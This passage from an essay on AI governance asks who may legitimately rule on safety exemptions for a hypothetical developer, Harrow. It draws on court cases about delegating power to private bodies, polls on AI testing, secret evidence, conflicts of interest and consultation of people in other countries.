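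Making a ruling public can conflict with safety. If a regulator refuses Harrow's claim because a certain kind of fine-tuning makes the model useful to poisoners, poisoners would learn what to do from a full explanation. Even from a bare refusal, thieves might learn whose weights are worth stealing. The regulator could publish its standard and its conclusion at once and the technical details later, but if the weights are already public, it may never be safe to publish those details.

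Impartiality can also conflict with democracy. An official who must win the next election has a reason to please voters and donors. Long fixed terms weaken that reason but make a bad official harder to remove.

A treaty body has a different problem because much of its authority comes from the consent of governments. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a government that abuses its own citizens has no legitimacy to pass on, and that weak states often consent because staying out would harm them too much. They still treat the continuing consent of democratic states as a condition an institution should normally meet. *The Elusive Basis of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2004) notes that many international organizations were widely accepted because their narrow mandates made them resemble bureaucracies more than governments, and that this acceptance comes under strain when their decisions affect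 other areas. An AI inspectorate that counted chips would fit that older pattern, but deciding whether a navy really needed Harrow's model would take it beyond such a narrow mandate.

### Legal limits on private deciders

An auditor whose rulings are binding must also be constitutional. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with representatives of the miners, set hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private persons power over companies whose interests might be opposed to their own.

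Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission approved, rejected or changed them. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

The Court applied the same idea to a private company. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates how much money the fund will need. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld the system 6–3. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the FCC had kept all the decision-making power and relied on the company only for non-binding advice. FDLI, an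 institute for food and drug law, adds that the Court pointed to the agency's authority over appointments at the company.

So if Congress let an auditor's finding exempt a developer unless a court overturned it, the law would be vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because no public body would control the auditor. Its defenders could cite *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), in which the Court upheld a law that let federal tobacco inspections begin in a market only if two thirds of the growers voted for them. Congress had written the rules, and the growers' vote was only a condition for applying them. Congress could describe an auditor's finding in the same way. But the growers voted on whether to accept rules for their own market, whereas an auditor would apply a vague safety standard on which strangers' lives might depend.

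It is less clear how much control the government must have over a private body. Congress put a private authority in charge of safety and doping rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the government's power to review the authority's penalties afterwards did not make the authority subordinate to the government, and two other appeals courts disagreed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider the dispute in light of *Consumers' Research*.

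States face a related limit. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbors block a home for the elderly poor by withholding their consent. The neighbors could refuse for selfish reasons, and no official could review their decision. A state law that let Vale veto Harrow's exemption would probably fail for the same reason.

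The EU's rule on delegating power comes from *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The authority that ran Europe's coal and steel market had let two private bodies in Brussels manage a levy on scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that the authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that it could strictly supervise. It could not delegate wide discretion, because that would shift responsibility for policy to someone else. The private bodies also had to meet the same duties as the authority, such as giving reasons. In a 2014 case about short selling, the Court allowed an EU agency somewhat more freedom because the agency was public and detailed criteria limited its powers.

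The European Commission could therefore probably let a private laboratory run a fixed set of tests and report whether a model passed. It would be much harder to justify letting the laboratory decide whether Harrow's model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, because that judgment involves the kind of discretion the Court said must stay with the authority.

Together, these cases suggest what a binding audit would need:

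- A law or regulation that states the test closely enough that the auditor is not making policy.
- A public body that can reexamine the finding on its merits and replace it, and is not limited to checking for fraud.
- A way for the developer, and ideally others, to bring a finding before that body.
- Written reasons from the auditor, so that the public body and the courts have something to review.

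With these safeguards, the auditor would be close to an adviser whose advice takes effect by default. That may be lawful in the United States, since the FCC's rules let the estimates for its fund take effect if the agency does not act within 14 days. But it would not necessarily be legitimate. If an understaffed agency let every finding take effect without reading it, the auditor would in fact be making the decisions, and nobody would be answerable for them.

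### What the public wants

Americans broadly support testing advanced AI but agree much less about who should judge the results. The Carnegie Endowment, the polling firm Verasight (2026) and CBS News have all asked about this, with CBS News doing so in *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) and *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment surveyed Californians again in 2026, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

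| Survey | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | 1,601 Californians, published October 2025 | Government should require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety and give a detailed plan for preventing harm | 77% agreed (57% strongly, 20% somewhat) |
| Carnegie Endowment, via Jefferson Public Radio | Californians, spring 2026 | Government should require testing of advanced AI models | About three in four agreed |
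| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 18–19, 2026 | Federal government should be able to block the release of AI systems deemed risky | 81% in favor |
| Verasight | Same survey | Government, and not tech companies, should have the final say on safety standards | 49% agreed |
| Verasight | Same survey | Trust the government more than leading developers to judge whether a model is safe | 30% did |
| CBS News | 2,064 US adults, May 13–15, 2026 | Whether US policy will make sure that AI is used appropriately | Two-thirds said certainly or probably not |
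| CBS News | 2,051 US adults, September 16–18, 2026 | Who should manage AI | Companies and government together |

According to the Verasight figures, 81 percent would let the government block a release but only 30 percent trust its judgment more than the developers', so at least 51 percent would give it that power without trusting it more. Some of them may trust neither side, or may want the government to act on an independent expert's advice. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority favor making companies meet independent safety benchmarks, which fits that reading.

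People also doubt the politicians who would be in charge. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party had an advantage in handling AI (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Californians are divided about which government should act. *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff* (Sektnan, 2026) reported that in April 2026, 42 percent preferred state-led rules and 38 percent preferred national ones. The survey sampled only 500 adults (DHM Research, *DHM California Pulse Survey*, 2026), so the 4-point gap could easily be chance.

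The wording probably affects the answers. In June 2026 AIPI (2026), a think tank, asked about letting government experts test models before release, in a question that first mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. That list may well have made respondents more supportive of testing. None of the questions in the table asked who should decide whether a developer is exempt. Someone who favors mandatory tests can also favor generous exemptions, or have no view on exemptions.

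Opinion polls can show whether a decider is likely to have public support, and they can help a legislature choose which harms to take most seriously. California's frontier law is mostly about catastrophes, but in Carnegie's 2025 survey, 72 percent of Californians listed privacy among their biggest worries about AI, while 38 percent listed chemical, biological or radiological weapons. But a poll is a weak form of authorization, since respondents answer in seconds and nobody is responsible for the result. It also cannot show that a decider's rulings are correct or that the decider is impartial. Harrow would have a stake in the ruling on its own model even if 90 percent of people trusted it to decide.

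Officials may also misread public opinion. TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), which surveyed 1,400 California adults and ran focus groups with 21 people, criticized the state's privacy agency for arguing that voters did not want restrictions on AI systems. TechEquity campaigns on technology policy and has its own views, but evidence can settle a disagreement like this.

California has also asked people for their own ideas. In May 2026, the state opened its online program, Engaged California, to every resident for a discussion of AI. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that drew the most support: holding companies accountable for harm, limiting the effects of AI's resource use, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Participants could raise ideas a pollster had not thought of, such as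 asking companies to "open up their black box". But people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so a good survey would better show what Californians as a whole think.

### Evidence that only cleared officials may see

Suppose the government refuses Harrow's claim because the model did well on a classified test of attacks on power grids. Even if the officials are impartial and right, Harrow cannot respond to the test results because it has not seen them.

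American courts have required a partial solution to this problem. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell four wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence before losing its property, but not to see the classified evidence. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), holding that detained terrorism suspects must be told enough about the allegations to answer them effectively. Losing an exemption is much less serious than losing one's freedom, so Harrow may be entitled to less. Still, the government could tell Harrow that the problem is power grids, not chemistry, which would let Harrow run its own tests.

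It is worse when secret evidence supports the exemption, because Harrow then has no reason to complain and the people exposed to the risk have no way to challenge the evidence. The US court that approves secret surveillance normally hears only from the government, but in 2015 Congress provided for outsiders with security clearances to argue before it in important cases. Similar outsiders could argue against exemptions. The public would still have to take a good deal on trust, so it matters whether officials publish everything else they safely can: the standard, the number of claims granted, and who reviewed them. Otherwise, outsiders would have little reason to accept even a correct secret ruling.

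### A government that depends on the developer

Suppose the government buys $480 million of Harrow's $800 million in annual sales. Refusing Harrow an exemption could disrupt the government's own operations, so the government is partly judging its own case. It could also be biased against a supplier it wanted to punish, as some suspected after the Fable 5 directive.

In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered an Ohio mayor who also judged traffic cases. The fines and related fees went to the village rather than to him, and in some years they supplied more than a third of its revenue. The Court held that he was not impartial, and that a later appeal to a proper judge did not fix the problem. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Court allowed a federal office to keep child labor penalties that made up less than 1 percent of its budget, partly because the official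 who assessed them acted more like a prosecutor than a judge.

These cases concern money that the decider's own rulings bring in, so they would not automatically disqualify a government that buys from Harrow. But their reasoning suggests that it matters how much of the decider's budget or work depends on the ruling. An office with no AI contracts has a much better claim to impartiality than the navy that uses Harrow's model, even if both belong to the same government.

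An office that rules on exemptions is hard to separate from the government's interest in tax revenue. *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (Walters, 2026) points out that California is trying to get tougher on AI while relying on the proceeds of AI stock to support its budget. Taxing a company can't by itself disqualify a government from regulating it, because every government taxes the companies it regulates. The concern is greater when a few companies supply a large share of the revenue and one ruling could move their share prices. A state in that position could still rule legitimately, but it would have a greater need to publish its reasons and to have a reviewer outside its control.

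### Risk to people in other countries

Suppose Harrow's government exempts a model whose weights Harrow will release to everyone. The country's voters authorized the regulator, which is impartial and held a fair hearing. People in Kenya or Peru face the same risk as people at home, but they could not vote for the legislature or speak at the hearing. Buchanan and Keohane call this a general weakness of democratic states, which answer to their own citizens and tend to disregard foreigners' legitimate interests. The ruling may therefore bind Harrow and Vale without giving people in Kenya or Peru a reason to accept it.

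Environmental law has a procedure for consulting people in other countries whom a decision could harm. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause significant harm across a border must notify the countries that may be affected. The public in those countries can comment, and the planning country must take the comments into account and send the affected countries its final decision with reasons. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain should have notified its neighbors about the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, because Britain could not rule out serious harm abroad from a major accident. The committee's reasoning fits AI exemptions well, since they also involve a small chance of a very large harm.

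The convention lets foreigners comment on a decision but not veto it. That seems a reasonable compromise, because requiring every affected country's consent would let any government block any model. But the comparison is weaker because a power station threatens mainly its neighbors, whereas an open model could affect almost every country. Most of those countries have nobody who could assess Harrow's tests in time to comment.

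Smaller countries could share that work. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, Jefferson Public Radio reported, and Canada's ambassador to the United Nations suggested that mid-sized countries could pool their economic influence with California's. A jointly run laboratory could test Harrow's model during the comment period and send the regulator its findings. The regulator could still disagree, but it would have to explain its reasons to the people bearing the risk.
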